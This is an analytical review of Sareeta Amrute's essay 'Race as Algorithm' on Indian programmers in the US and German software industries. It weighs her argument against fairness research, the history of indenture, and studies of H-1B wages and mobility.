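# Sareeta Amrute's "Bored Techies Being Casually Racist: Race as Algorithm"

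## The essay and what it means by race as an algorithm

"Bored Techies Being Casually Racist: Race as Algorithm" is a 2020 essay by the anthropologist Sareeta Amrute about Indian programmers in the US and German software industries, published in the journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. Amrute studies racialization, the process through which people come to treat a group as a race with fixed traits. She argues that race in the software industry behaves rather like an algorithm, sorting workers in the background and adjusting to the setting. Indian programmers end up in temporary jobs, their employers treat their culture as a business asset, and open racism seems to come from outside the firm. The title comes from a Seattle programmer's joke about defaced posters in his office building.

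Amrute earned her doctorate at the University of Chicago and was teaching anthropology at the University of Washington when she wrote the essay. Her book *Encoding Race, Encoding Class: Indian IT Workers in Berlin* came out in 2016. In January 2019 she became the first director of research at Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of technology (Data & Society 2018). She later founded its program on trust online, and in March 2025 she became one of its outside affiliates (Data & Society 2025). She is now associate professor of strategic design and management at The New School in New York. According to her faculty page, The New School's *Sareeta Amrute*, she also runs a Lab for AI, Ethics, and Creative Labor there with her colleague Andrew Shea.

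*Bored Techies Being Casually Racist* (Amrute, 2020) draws on ethnographic observation in tech offices and interviews with programmers "over five years". Amrute lived in Berlin from 2002 to 2004, returned in 2006 and 2009, and had been living in Seattle since 2008. She does not say how many people she interviewed, so readers cannot tell how common the attitudes in her scenes are. Her claim concerns an industry that spans Germany and the United States, and she uses scenes from either city to illustrate it rather than treating the countries as two equivalent cases. An authorised Portuguese translation by Guilherme Martins Batista, *Raça como Algoritmo*, appeared in the Brazilian journal *Fronteiras – estudos midiáticos* in 2021.

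### From race as technology to race as algorithm

The concept extends the earlier idea of race as technology, on which the media scholars Beth Coleman and Wendy Chun each published an article in the same 2009 issue of the journal *Camera Obscura*. They proposed asking what race does and leaving aside whether racial traits are real. For example, a law that reserves certain jobs for white applicants sorts people whether or not the biology behind it is sound, and in that respect it resembles a tool. For Coleman, one can see race this way only after detaching it from its history as a biological fact. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin took up the idea in *Race after Technology* (2019), where she calls race "a form of technology itself". Her example is Beauty AI, a beauty contest judged by software. She points out that the same kind of automated judgement extends to health, intelligence, criminality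 and employment.

Coleman thought that if race is a tool, people might put it to less hierarchical uses. Amrute grants the possibility but does not pursue it, because race has historically been a tool for grouping and ranking populations, and she thinks the software industry still uses it that way. She also thinks the way the tool works has changed. Older racial classification relied on natural science and claimed to know what people essentially were. In the software industry, race has more to do with using correlations to predict how well a person will fit a task.

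Amrute starts with a definition from Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote the standard reference work on algorithms. He defines an algorithm as a way to solve a specific problem in a fixed number of steps, given specific inputs. She adds, from the sociology of technology, that algorithms come in many kinds and contain past human decisions. She then picks out three features for her own purpose.

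Most algorithms group and sort in the background, with little oversight. Amrute claims that hiring practices and temporary visas such as the American H-1B similarly channel South Asian programmers into casual labour, without anyone having to mention race. Casual labour here means work for a limited time or only when needed, without a right to continued employment.

Algorithms that run over time can also produce latent variables. In statistics, a latent variable is an unobserved quantity inferred from observed ones. Amrute uses the term more loosely, for a correlation that nobody built into the system and that people later take to be meaningful. She has in mind the correlation between India and cheap, replaceable labour, which a firm can regard as an accident of recruitment and screening rather than something it chose. Elsewhere she applies the term to racism itself, which firms treat as a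 variable external to them. The two uses are hard to fit together, since one concerns a pattern in a firm's own workforce and the other an attitude that the firm disowns.

Finally, many algorithms produce rankings, which have a long tail of low-placed results. In the essay, this tail corresponds to the abuse of Indian programmers that firms keep off their own premises but that continues elsewhere.

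This list omits adjustment, which the argument depends on more than anything listed. An algorithm can change in response to feedback. Amrute argues that race adapted in this way when firms came to prize diversity, and began to mark useful cultural knowledge as well as cheap labour. She calls the result productive diversity, the treatment of workers' cultural difference as a source of ideas, markets and profit. She uses it to explain the essay's central puzzle, which is how the same Indian programmer can be an asset at one moment and a thief of American jobs the next. If we think of racism only as exclusion, we will struggle to explain why the programmer is an asset, and we will miss the accusation of theft if we look only at a firm's diversity policy.

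### Biased software and racial categories

Most research on race and algorithms studies software that treats racial groups unequally, which is not what Amrute means by race as algorithm. Amrute lists the causes this research has found. Search engines serve advertisers, which Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) connects with the pornographic treatment of Black women in search results. The people who write the software are mostly young, white, male and privileged. Hate groups manipulate search results. Amrute considers exposing such cases crucial but limited, because it suggests that racism is a violation engineers can find and correct, and it confines the discussion of race to those terms.

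Amrute's essay uses "algorithm" as a comparison throughout. It doesn't examine a computer program, audit hiring software, or analyze code or a dataset. Suppose a firm's program for ranking job applicants marked down Indian names. A fairness researcher would measure the gap and repair the program. Amrute would still ask why the industry has so many temporary jobs to fill and why Indian programmers seem the natural people to fill them.

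Some researchers inside the field made a related complaint at about the same time. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, four Google researchers (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) object that fairness research treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, like height, when it is a relation between groups that institutions create and maintain. Their best example is the field's most famous dispute, over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that the program gave high risk scores to Black and white defendants at different rates. The argument that followed depended on the racial labels in the records of Broward County, Florida, and one of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned them. Race in police records can come from the person concerned, from other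 state files or from an officer's judgment of their appearance, and the race recorded for one person can differ between records.

The solution is less clear. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, had already argued that a system that ignores race will reproduce the inequality in its data, while a system that uses racial categories relies on labels that are unequal by definition. They suggested letting a program find race-like groups in data on residential segregation. Hanna and colleagues resist this, because people will read the new groups as races anyway, and because groups that make sense for housing may not make sense for schools or courts. Like Amrute, they cite Chun and Benjamin on race as technology, but they want more careful measurement, while she measures nothing. Their paper slightly weakens her picture of the field, because they are fairness researchers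 who want to study the social processes behind racial inequality as well as the software.

*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) provides evidence on whether the criticism fits the field as a whole. It covers 60 papers on fairness and race from the first three years (2018–2020) of the field's leading conference, now known as FAccT. Of these, 36 gave race some formal definition, but 12 of the 36 left the categories blank for a later user to fill in. The other 24 used 14 different sets of categories, most commonly Black and white only (11 papers). Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their choice, and the reasons were often technical, such as a method that could handle only two groups. One paper had no data on race and used the first two-valued variable in the dataset instead.

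Abdu and colleagues found an Asian category in only five of the 14 sets. This matters for Amrute's subject because most of this research would have left out an Indian programmer, or grouped them with everyone else who was neither Black nor white. The sample is small, comes from one conference's early years, and had a single coder, and Abdu and colleagues claim nothing beyond it. But *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) found the same pattern in research on language software, where most papers that sorted people by race used only Black and white, and often inferred race from a person's name.

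Since then the discussion has turned to remedies. In *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, Mickel (2024) designed a form on which developers record the racial categories they chose and the assumptions behind them. Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise*. They regard the usual categories as an American export that fits Europe badly, and would replace them with whatever traits drive discrimination in a given place, such as skin tone, language or nationality. Their approach suits Amrute's material better than any list of races, since nationality matters a great deal to her programmers in Berlin. The position paper *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) also shifts attention from a person's label to the conditions around them.

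*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system, already in large-scale use, that makes probabilistic estimates of the race or ethnicity of a service's members so that the operator can check its AI for bias without exposing the sensitive data. The paper calls race "admittedly socially-constructed" but estimates it anyway, on the grounds that nobody can find racial disparities without some racial data. This position is reasonable, but it means that a computer program now assigns race in the background. That program is very nearly a literal race algorithm, and Amrute's metaphor has no obvious place for one whose purpose is to catch discrimination.

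### New races or old ones

Other scholars pose a different challenge because they think computing changes what race is. In the 1990s the sociologist Paul Gilroy argued that medical imaging ought to let people renounce the concept of race, because all bodies are the same at the scale of an MRI scan. Phan and Wark (2021), in *Racial Formations as Data Formations*, treat this argument as a provocation but don't quite endorse it. They claim that large-scale data processing produces new racial groupings as well as reproducing old ones. A system can group people by their tastes, interests and location, and those people may never see the group or learn that they belong to it. On this account, race becomes "an epiphenomenon of processes of classifying and sorting", meaning a by-product of them.

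In Amrute's account, race itself does the sorting, and it builds on racial orders developed in the nineteenth century to categorise populations. Her extended example is indenture, the contract that bound Indian and Chinese workers to an employer for a fixed term on British colonial plantations after slavery. On this view, today's temporary programmers fill a position that existed before computers.

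Amrute's account fits the people in her essay better than Phan and Wark's does. They have no doubt about which group others put them in, and the markers are old and visible: a bindi on a poster, clothing, and food. Phan and Wark themselves say that old forms of racism tend to persist. Their argument applies to settings where no person looks at another, such as targeted advertising, so both accounts can be true.

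A law review article, *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, suggests how they might be connected. It begins with Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant and US Army veteran who applied for citizenship when the law restricted naturalisation to white people and people of African birth or descent. An appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether a "high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood" counted as white, and the justices answered that, as a matter of common knowledge, he did not. The decision about his race drew on caste, religion and birthplace, but was then treated as a fact of nature. The article argues that programmers who now decide which variables stand in for race, often relying on old intuitions, exercise a similar power and can create new classes of people by doing so.

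### Does the comparison hold?

Race as Amrute describes it does not meet Knuth's definition of an algorithm, which requires definite steps, each precise enough that whoever carries it out knows exactly what to do. Amrute specifies no such steps. One can guess at the inputs (nationality, visa status, perhaps accent) and at an output (a debugging job on a limited contract). But the recruiters, consular officials, project managers and colleagues whose decisions connect the two follow no common procedure and often disagree.

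Amrute's three features belong to search engines, credit scores and recommendation systems as companies run them, not to algorithms in general. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is an algorithm, but it doesn't sort people, infer a latent variable or have a long tail. So the essay is comparing race to a kind of commercial system that already mixes code, staff, rules and business interests. This makes the comparison more apt but less informative, since race in a firm resembles these systems partly because the systems themselves resemble firms.

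A more serious problem is that almost any observation can be made to fit the idea of adjustment. A manager praising an Indian programmer's knowledge of Indian customers and a stranger abusing the same man in a park both count as race sorting workers. Evidence that white programmers on the same visas get the same tasks, questions from colleagues and prospects could count against the claim, but Amrute offers no such comparison.

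The best reply is that Amrute offers the concept as "a device to unpack how race is made productive within digital economies", not as a theory to test in that way. Such a device doesn't need a list of steps. It works if it helps readers notice sorting that would otherwise pass for ordinary business, and ask how the sorting changes from one setting to another. The looseness matters less by that standard, but it also means that the argument depends on the individual cases, since the concept is not evidence for them.

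Much of this could already be seen through the idea of institutional racism, a term from the 1960s for disadvantage that an organisation's ordinary rules produce without anyone intending it. That idea covers sorting in the background. It accounts less well for racial difference as something a firm values and profits from, or for how the valued and despised versions of the same worker depend on each other. Here the metaphor adds the idea of adjustment. Amrute also wants it to put the corporation and the society around it in a single frame, so that a firm cannot treat hostility to immigrants as unrelated to its hiring. One could make all of these points without the word "algorithm", which also has a drawback. Unlike a real algorithm, race has no owner who can inspect it and switch it off, and describing it as a procedure that runs by itself may make it harder to say which manager decided what.

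Published criticism of the term is hard to find, and so are studies that apply it to other groups of workers. The clearest continuation is Amrute's own lecture, *Racist Tropes and Labor Discipline*, given for a Microsoft series on race and technology. In it she traced how stereotypes of Asian workers as model, machine-like engineers circulate inside tech companies, then discussed caste discrimination in the same industry as a related phenomenon. She had already remarked in the essay that Indians can use caste, region and religion to dominate other Indians.

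## The defaced posters in Seattle: temporary visas and replaceable workers

The essay opens with Sid, a programmer in Seattle, noticing that someone had drawn on a poster on the back wall of an elevator. Every person in the picture now had a large bindi, the mark many Hindu women wear on the forehead, and a man with a moustache had angry red eyes. A few days later Sid found a second poster defaced in the same way, advertising a company games and film night that included a Bollywood film. This time the eyes were bright green, and one figure had a new heart tattoo declaring love for his mother. Sid photographed both posters, but Amrute leaves the pictures out because of strict terms of use and because she wants to keep people anonymous.

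Sid showed the photographs over dinner to Reshma, an engineer, and Vinay, a product manager, two friends with other tech jobs in Seattle. He attributed the drawings to a bored tech worker being casually racist. Reshma thought an Indian had made them, and said she used to do the same kind of thing in her history books when she was bored at school. Vinay suspected a disgruntled white engineer. The friends also wondered whether the person was mentally unstable, a possibility Amrute does not pursue. When she asked whether they should report the drawings, all three balked. Vinay guessed that the firm would only hang another poster by the elevator, explaining how not to deface elevator posters.

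Sid reads the drawings as racism that comes out when office workers have time to fill between projects. Reshma reads them as a sign of an Indian programmer's boredom, and perhaps a muffled protest against the job. Amrute keeps both readings, without trying to settle who drew them, because together they connect hostility to Indians with the dull, insecure work that many Indians do. She makes this connection through the word "casual". Casual racism is offhand and seems less blameworthy than organised hatred, while a casual worker is hired for a limited time. She argues that a long history of giving temporary work to particular races makes Indian engineers look suited to replaceable jobs.

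The scene is thin evidence for Amrute's argument about temporary labour, which has to rest on other material. She can use the drawings whoever made them, so they don't count for or against her argument. Only Reshma and Vinay hold H-1B visas, but Sid, who grew up in California, was just as unwilling to report the drawings. The reason they gave was that the firm would do nothing useful, not that they feared for their visas.

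### From indenture to the H-1B

Amrute begins the history of casual labour with Europe's seasonal farm workers and travelling craftsmen, whom states classed as having no right to employment. She thinks casual labour became a global system on the plantations of the British Empire. Around the abolition of slavery in 1834, colonial authorities looked for substitute workers in Hong Kong, Calcutta and Bombay. These ports were full of poor migrants from the countryside, many of them hungry because landowners had switched their fields to crops such as indigo and opium.

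*The Agreement and the Girmitiya* (2021), a legal history in the *Harvard Law Review*, supports this part of the story. Planters in Mauritius arranged for 39 indentured Indians to arrive on 1 August 1834, the day abolition took effect. By 1917, when recruitment stopped, the system had moved more than 1.3 million Indians to British colonies, usually for terms of three to five years. Officials wrote explicitly about race. In a secret memo of 1803, the Colonial Office had proposed bringing "a free race of cultivators" to Trinidad. It meant Chinese workers, who it expected would stay apart from the enslaved Africans and so make a revolt less dangerous. Mauritius later passed laws that renewed contracts automatically and punished unemployment with prison or forced labour, and organising with six months' hard labour.

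In Amrute's Jamaican example, sugar planters in the decades after 1843 increasingly hired people only when they strictly needed them, and laid off craftsmen on slack days of the week as well as between harvests. She treats this and indenture as versions of casual labour, since both limited the time for which an employer paid. But an indentured worker could not leave for years, while a day labourer could leave at any time and had no assurance of work the next day. The H-1B has features of both, which is one reason the word "casual" has to cover such different arrangements.

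In the United States, Chinese contract workers helped build the transcontinental railroad. Their contracts then became a justification for the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882, on the argument that people held to low wages for seven years or more were not free labourers. In the 1950s, West Germany recruited guest workers to rebuild its bombed cities and designed the programme to keep them low-skilled, mobile and temporary. Amrute regards this design as the innovation that governments later applied to skilled workers, through the H-1B visa from 1990 and the German Green Card from 2000.

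This history shows that governments and employers have repeatedly filled labour gaps with foreigners on limited terms, and have often described them as naturally suited to the work. It does not show that today's managers inherited the idea from planters. Amrute would need evidence that lawmakers or recruiters drew on the earlier schemes. She has it for the German Green Card, which borrowed from both the guest worker programme and the H-1B, but offers none for the H-1B itself. The H-1B's closest legal predecessor is American, since Congress created it by splitting the H-1 visa of 1952.

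Khosla (2026), in *The H-1B Visa and Coolie Form*, a master's thesis from the University of Chicago, pays more attention to the differences. "Coolie" was the colonial name, now an insult, for Indian and Chinese labourers. Caribbean colonies came to want settlers as well as plantation workers, especially after 1870, so officials tried to keep families together and encouraged women to come. The H-1B admits spouses but restricts their right to work. The visa also requires a degree, whereas many indentured workers arrived with no experience of farm labour. Plantations depended on keeping workers in place, and labourers needed a pass to leave the estate, whereas software companies want workers they can move or drop as projects change.

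Khosla therefore argues that the visa imitates indenture rather than simply continuing it. He calls the visa a "pastiche" that makes cheap Indian labour seem like common sense. His account is more careful than Amrute's, but his main evidence for the imitation is Hari Kunzru's novel *Transmission* (2004), in which a colleague tells an Indian programmer that he is on a "slave visa". The novel is good evidence that people make the comparison, but it can't establish that the visa works through that comparison.

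### What a worker loses by leaving

The employer, not the worker, applies for an H-1B. As Clemens (2026) explains in *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs*, the firm must first promise to pay the local prevailing wage for the job or what it pays similar staff, whichever is higher. It then enters a lottery, because private firms can get only 85,000 new visas a year, 20,000 of them reserved for people with advanced American degrees. About 336,000 people were in the draw for fiscal year 2026. The visa lasts three years and can be renewed for another three. People far enough along in an application for a green card (permanent residence) can extend it further.

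Amrute says in a footnote that this is weaker than bonded labour in the strict sense, where someone works for an employer to pay off a debt. H-1B workers are free to leave, but in her account those who do lose their right of residence and their place in the green card queue. The rules are somewhat looser than that. According to *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (Hunt, 2017), a worker can switch jobs as soon as a new employer files a petition, without waiting for approval. Someone who leaves without a new job has sixty days to find one.

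The green card queue is the harder part, and Wright (2026) sets out its stages in *The Missing Margin*. The employer first files a labour certification to establish that no qualified American is available for the job. A worker who leaves between that filing and the approval of the employer's next petition has to start again. A worker who leaves after the approval keeps their place in the queue, but the new employer must repeat the paperwork, which takes one to two years. Workers can change employers freely 180 days after filing the final application, which they cannot file until a green card is available. Most nationalities wait 18 to 24 months before they can file, and Indians wait seven to ten years or more. Amrute is right that leaving an employer is hard, but the difficulty depends on the stage a worker has reached and is much greater for Indians.

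She also claims that dependence on the employer keeps workers quiet about exploitation. The poster scene doesn't show this, but New Labor Forum's *Resentment and Recrimination* offers some support. It draws on 31 interviews with Indian tech workers, who worried that an employer would refuse to sponsor their visas if they joined a protest.

Amrute writes that about 75,000 new H-1B visas are issued each year, that three-quarters go to the tech industry, and that three in five holders come from India. She also gives annual figures of 15,000 for Germany, 20,000 for Australia and 90,000 for Britain, and a worldwide total of about 150,000 temporary tech workers. That total is doubtful because the four figures add up to 200,000, she does not explain the difference, and the Australian visa she counts gives permanent residence without an employer's sponsorship.

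The American figures have since changed a little. In *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand*, Borjas (2026) counts about 25,000 new visas a year at universities and other non-profit employers, in addition to the 85,000 for private firms. Indians received more than 70 percent of H-1B visas in 2023. The share of visas that go to tech depends on how tech is defined. Khosla gives 66 percent for computer-related occupations in 2022, while CSIS's *Practical H-1B Reforms to Serve U.S. Economic Interests* gives about 48 percent for professional, scientific and technical services from 2021 to 2024. Neither category matches Amrute's "tech industry", but her figure of three-quarters looks high compared with both.

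### The managers' explanations

In Berlin, Amrute asked managers what work they gave programmers from India and China. They said Asians suited the drudgery because they were more mathematical and enjoyed routine. Some said that people from overpopulated regions, with fierce competition for jobs, were naturally hard workers. She compares this with studies of electronics factories, where managers credit their workers with nimble fingers. Colonial tea planters in Assam reasoned similarly and charted recruitment rates for different "types" of labourer by their supposed hardiness.

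These explanations are the essay's most direct evidence that employers sort by race, since they concern what Indians and Chinese are supposedly like, not visas. But Amrute does not check whether Indians got more routine work than other programmers with the same experience. The managers may also have hired Indians on temporary visas to fill routine jobs and come up with the reasons afterwards. That would still be racialization in Amrute's sense, but the stereotype would result from the hiring rather than cause it.

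### Are visa holders cheap?

American employers have to report the salary they offer each H-1B worker, so economists can test at least part of the claim. Borjas, who teaches at Harvard, linked employers' labour applications to their petitions for individual workers, which Bloomberg News had obtained through a freedom of information request. He then compared new H-1B workers from fiscal years 2021 to 2024 with US-born graduates in the American Community Survey, a large household survey. Both groups were aged 21 to 50 and worked full-time for private employers. His regression is

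log *w* = *Xβ* + *γH* + *m* + *d* + *t* + *ε*

where *w* is a worker's wage, *X* covers education, age, gender and occupation, and *m*, *d* and *t* adjust for metropolitan area, industry and year. *H* is 1 for an H-1B worker and 0 for a native, and *ε* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The number of interest is *γ*, the pay gap between workers who are alike in all the listed respects.

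Before any adjustment, H-1B workers earned about 4 percent more than natives. That advantage disappeared once Borjas adjusted for their concentration in high-wage cities, and after all his adjustments they earned 15.5 percent less. The gap varied widely by firm. It was close to zero at Google and IBM, while Amazon and Meta paid their H-1B staff more than comparable natives earned. At Wipro and Tech Mahindra, two of the outsourcing companies that bring many Indian programmers to the United States, it was over 35 percent. But three-quarters of the H-1B workers were employed outside the 25 firms that used the visa most, and the gap for them was 18 percent.

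The first version of Borjas's study, from February 2026, estimated a 16 percent pay gap between H-1B workers and natives and drew two detailed critiques. At the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, He and Ozimek objected that it compared H-1B salaries from several years of high inflation with natives' earnings in 2023 alone. It also located H-1B workers by their workplace and natives by their home, which matters if people commute from cheaper areas. After correcting both problems, they preferred an estimate of 5.1 percent. They also found that visa holders aged 22 and 23 earned over 20 percent more than natives of the same age, and that visa holders earned less only from about age 34.

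Clemens raised similar objections about years and places, and added two more. Borjas had filled in missing education levels for more than a third of the workers in the later years without saying so. He had also compared H-1B workers starting a job with natives who had been with their employers for over six years on average. Clemens estimated a pay gap of 1.2 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. He also pointed out that the visa records contain only base salary, while the survey includes natives' bonuses, stock and income from second jobs. Allowing for that, he concluded that H-1B workers earn roughly 6 percent more than comparable natives.

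Borjas, in *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available*, accepted some of this. He switched to metropolitan areas and used native earnings from all four years, and the gap hardly changed. Borjas argues that He and Ozimek match the wrong years, because most of the salary in a petition filed in 2023 is paid in 2024, while half the earnings in the 2023 survey date from 2022. He says that dropping workers with missing education makes little difference and that allowing for seniority lowers the gap only to 12.6 percent. Borjas also found much the same result for natives with a single job. His reply does not mention bonuses or stock, which matter a good deal in tech pay. Clemens deliberately addresses only the first version, so several of his corrections no longer apply as they stand.

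The average gap is therefore unsettled. Estimates range from a 15 percent penalty to a 6 percent premium, though they use largely the same records. There is more agreement about where pay is low. Like Borjas, He and Ozimek associate low pay with the large outsourcing firms. "Cheap" fits those firms much better than it fits Google, a distinction Amrute's essay does not make.

None of these estimates shows whether visa holders earn less than their work is worth to the firm, as Clemens himself points out. This matters for what critics of the visa mean by "cheap." The phrase "high-income cheap labor," proposed in New Labor Forum, describes people who earn well but whose restricted rights lower their bargaining power. A programmer earning $120,000 could be cheap in that sense even if a native colleague earned the same.

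### Are they replaceable?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 1,115,069 job changes by H-1B workers between fiscal years 2005 and 2024, and argues that this refutes the claim that they are indentured. The yearly number rose from about 24,000 to a record 123,888 in 2022, then fell to 63,865 in 2024. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many workers could have changed jobs. Borjas divides the 2024 figure by an estimated 680,000 visa holders and gets 9.4 percent, compared with 20 to 25 percent a year for comparable workers. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the H-1B figure covers only moves to another H-1B employer, while the figure for comparable workers includes people who leave a job for other reasons.

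Hunt used surveys of graduates from 2003 to 2015 and found that people on temporary work visas changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar natives. Job changes rose sharply once workers received a green card, which suggested that the green card application had reduced their mobility by about 20 percent while it was pending. The surveys did not distinguish the H-1B from other work visas, and they missed people who stayed only briefly.

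Wright followed H-1B workers through the green card process by matching their LinkedIn histories to visa records. Before their employer filed the labour certification, they changed employers about as often as natives. Afterwards they changed employers less often, and their internal moves, such as promotions and new roles, fell by 58 to 65 percent, with no comparable change among natives. Wright attributes the fall in internal moves to firms having less reason to promote someone who can't credibly threaten to leave. The before-and-after comparison covers only 8 to 9 percent of the H-1B workers he identified, and a job title on LinkedIn is an imperfect record of a promotion. The result is compatible with Cato's million job changes, since many workers can move fairly freely until their employer begins to sponsor them for a green card.

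Being stuck doesn't make a worker replaceable, though, since a firm that sponsors a green card generally hopes to keep the worker. The better evidence for Amrute's claim concerns people whom firms never sponsored for one. Hunt cites figures showing that at least seven of the fifteen largest H-1B employers sponsored at most 5 percent of their visa workers for green cards. She also reports a study of six Indian IT firms by Depew, Norlander and Sørensen. Of the workers who started in the United States between 2003 and 2005, half had gone back to India by 2011, 36 percent had quit, apparently for other American firms, and only 14 percent were still with the original firm in the United States. This is the temporary labour Amrute describes, and it dates from around the time of her research in Berlin.

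### Visa status and race

Even a large, undisputed pay gap between H-1B workers and natives would not show that employers sort by race. The natives include Indian Americans, and the visa holders come from all over the world. Visa holders could earn less because the visa makes it harder to leave a job, because outsourcing firms pay badly, or because employers discount foreign experience.

To separate the effect of race from that of the visa, researchers could compare Indian programmers with programmers from countries such as Britain and Canada who hold the same visa, work in similar jobs and firms, and have similar experience. Ideally, they would compare workers who have not yet applied for green cards, because Indians face a longer queue, which ties them to their employers for longer. They could also compare Indian visa holders with US-born Indian Americans in the same jobs, where a gap would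 point to immigration status rather than race. Visa petitions list each worker's country of birth, so researchers could begin the British and Canadian comparison with records they already have.

According to Wright, the median wage offered at the labour certification stage was $93,000 both for Indians and for workers from all other countries except China. This is a rough first comparison that doesn't adjust for occupation or experience, but it gives no sign that Indians were offered less than others on the same visa.

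The green card queue is a better example of what Amrute has in mind. Every country has the same annual limit, so the law looks even-handed, yet Indians wait years longer because so many of them apply. However, the queue is based on birthplace, so a white engineer born in Mumbai would join the same one. Pay and queues also don't show how tasks are assigned, which the Berlin managers were explaining. Two programmers can earn the same salary while one designs the product and the other fixes its bugs, and neither visa petitions nor LinkedIn profiles would show that difference.

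## Offices in Berlin and a message board in Seattle: which talk about race firms allow

Germany's Green Card began in 2000, under a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that wanted to change the country's immigration policy. According to Amrute, the government argued that skills and knowledge now decide how fast an economy grows, and that Germany would gain by exchanging ideas with people of varied origins. The report she cites for this dates from 2001, so it is weak evidence of how ministers first made their case.

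In the debates over the scheme, Indian IT workers came to represent the good migrant, in contrast to Turkish workers and their children. Until 2000, German citizenship passed by descent, so the children of Turkish guest workers remained Turkish citizens even if they grew up in Germany. The state had also provided little teaching in German. Politicians, scholars and activists spoke of "parallel societies", immigrant circles with little connection to the rest of the population, and mostly had Muslims in mind. Amrute describes the good migrant as educated, docile, not Muslim, and willing to go wherever there was work and a visa. She quotes the commentator Yogeshwar, who wrote in 2010 that many Germans had suddenly decided Indians were genetically disposed to abstract thought.

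If Indians were welcome because they were unlike Turks, their welcome could end if people stopped seeing the difference. But Amrute quotes no politician making the comparison, and she doesn't say what happened to Muslim programmers from India. If religion mattered as much as she thinks, a Muslim from Hyderabad should have had a harder time in Berlin than a Hindu colleague on the same visa.

### Rajeshwari's second job

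In the Berlin offices Amrute visited in the mid-2000s, people asked Indian programmers about their customs but avoided talking about skin colour. They wanted to know why Indians have marigolds at weddings, why the programmers always brought food from home, and why they seemed so unconcerned about the Indian victims of a recent tsunami. Managers, colleagues and neighbours told Amrute that they asked such questions because they were open to the world.

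Rajeshwari worked in one of these offices as a debugger, listening through headphones for the ding her software made when it reached an error. After she came to Berlin, she began to wear the headphones over only one ear so she could hear her colleagues' questions. They had asked her why Indians love monkeys, why red is auspicious and what the name Lalita means. She felt she needed to have the answers as much as she needed to fix the bugs.

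One manager spoke of the *etwas anders*, the "something different", that Indian programmers brought. He thought they would understand Indian markets and come up with new products, and that he could learn about Indian consumers from the programmers. Another manager expected that some of them could go back to India after training in Germany and supervise programmers there, so he questioned them about the country.

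Amrute therefore counts answering questions as a second job. Rajeshwari's official work was debugging, but the questions took some of her attention away from it and she did not feel free to ignore them. Any benefit went to her colleagues and the firm. Her answers are also an example of productive diversity, because the firm may one day profit from knowledge of India.

The argument is weakest on how firms would make money from these conversations. Amrute names no product, sale or Indian office that came out of them, only managers who hoped for such results. It is hard to see what a firm would earn from knowing what Lalita means, and some of the questions were probably small talk. Rajeshwari's colleagues included Australians, but Amrute doesn't say whether anyone quizzed them about Australia, or whether they felt obliged to answer. That comparison would help to separate curiosity about newcomers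 from demands on Indians in particular. The managers' remarks are better evidence, since the managers said outright what they hoped to get.

### The post about Indian colleagues

In the summer of 2017 a programmer showed Amrute a post on the staff message board of a company with a Seattle office. Employees used such boards to discuss pay, office politics and skills, anonymously if they liked. A user called TwoIfBySea had asked why most Indians did not care about grooming, clothes or body odour. The user denied being a racist and mentioned two close Indian friends who had no such problem. In 30 minutes the post received 73 views, no likes and four comments. Two of the comments said that the user did fit the stereotype of a racist, and another said that some people don't notice their own smell. Moderators then took the post down and banned the pseudonym from that section of the board, and the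 user acquired the label "shitposter", meaning someone who posts only useless things.

Amrute also tells a story she heard about an architect who visited his wife at a Seattle startup. A woman in a hijab, whom he took to be Pakistani, greeted him and said he had to meet Mike, who looked exactly like him. He followed her into a room full of Indian and Chinese engineers and found that Mike was a chubby redhead who looked nothing like him. He told this as a story about harmless racism against a white man. Amrute argues that his good humour displays his tolerance and closes off the question of how the industry divides its work. Another white American at the company heard the story and said that nobody racist could rise into management there, because all the managers above a certain level were from India.

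Her other example is Google, where an employee wrote a memo in 2017 attacking the company's diversity programmes, especially those for women, as left-wing and authoritarian. Danielle Brown, the vice-president for diversity, replied that diversity and inclusion were fundamental to the company's success, and Google fired the employee. A fake advertisement then appeared that presented Steve Jobs as creative and Google's Indian-born chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as uncreative.

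Amrute infers from these scenes that firms punish open insults but allow friendly questions about food and dress, which makes the firms look tolerant. In her account, they don't ask why Indians so often have temporary contracts or routine tasks, because that arrangement doesn't look like an insult. Firms can then treat open abuse as a problem from outside.

Amrute argues that by removing the post from the message board, the firm treated open racism as the harm to repair and left alone the low value that the industry places on Indian programmers' work, which she thinks produces the stereotypes. She doesn't argue that the firm should have left the post up. She adds in a footnote that she does not regard all her scenes as equivalent, since some places are more welcoming to immigrants than others.

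This answer needs evidence about the division of labour at the firm that removed the post, and Amrute gives none. She does not say how many of its Indian programmers were temporary or what they worked on. A firm that treated its Indian staff well would have taken the post down just as quickly. The Google case is further from her subject because the memo was mainly about women. Amrute herself calls the case unusual, since a manifesto has an author whom the company can fire.

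### What Indian engineers say they hear

*Navigating Stereotypes* (Varma 2026) reports a larger set of experiences, drawn from interviews with 40 India-born scientists and engineers at American technology companies. The interviews come from a project that ran from 2017 to 2019, close in time to the Seattle post. Of the 40, 62 percent held H-1B visas, and all but three said they had met stereotypes about Indians. Among those 37, the most common stereotype was that Indians communicate poorly (43 percent), followed by being poor managers (35 percent) and being traditional (30 percent). About a quarter each mentioned being seen as technical, highly educated, hardworking or not really American.

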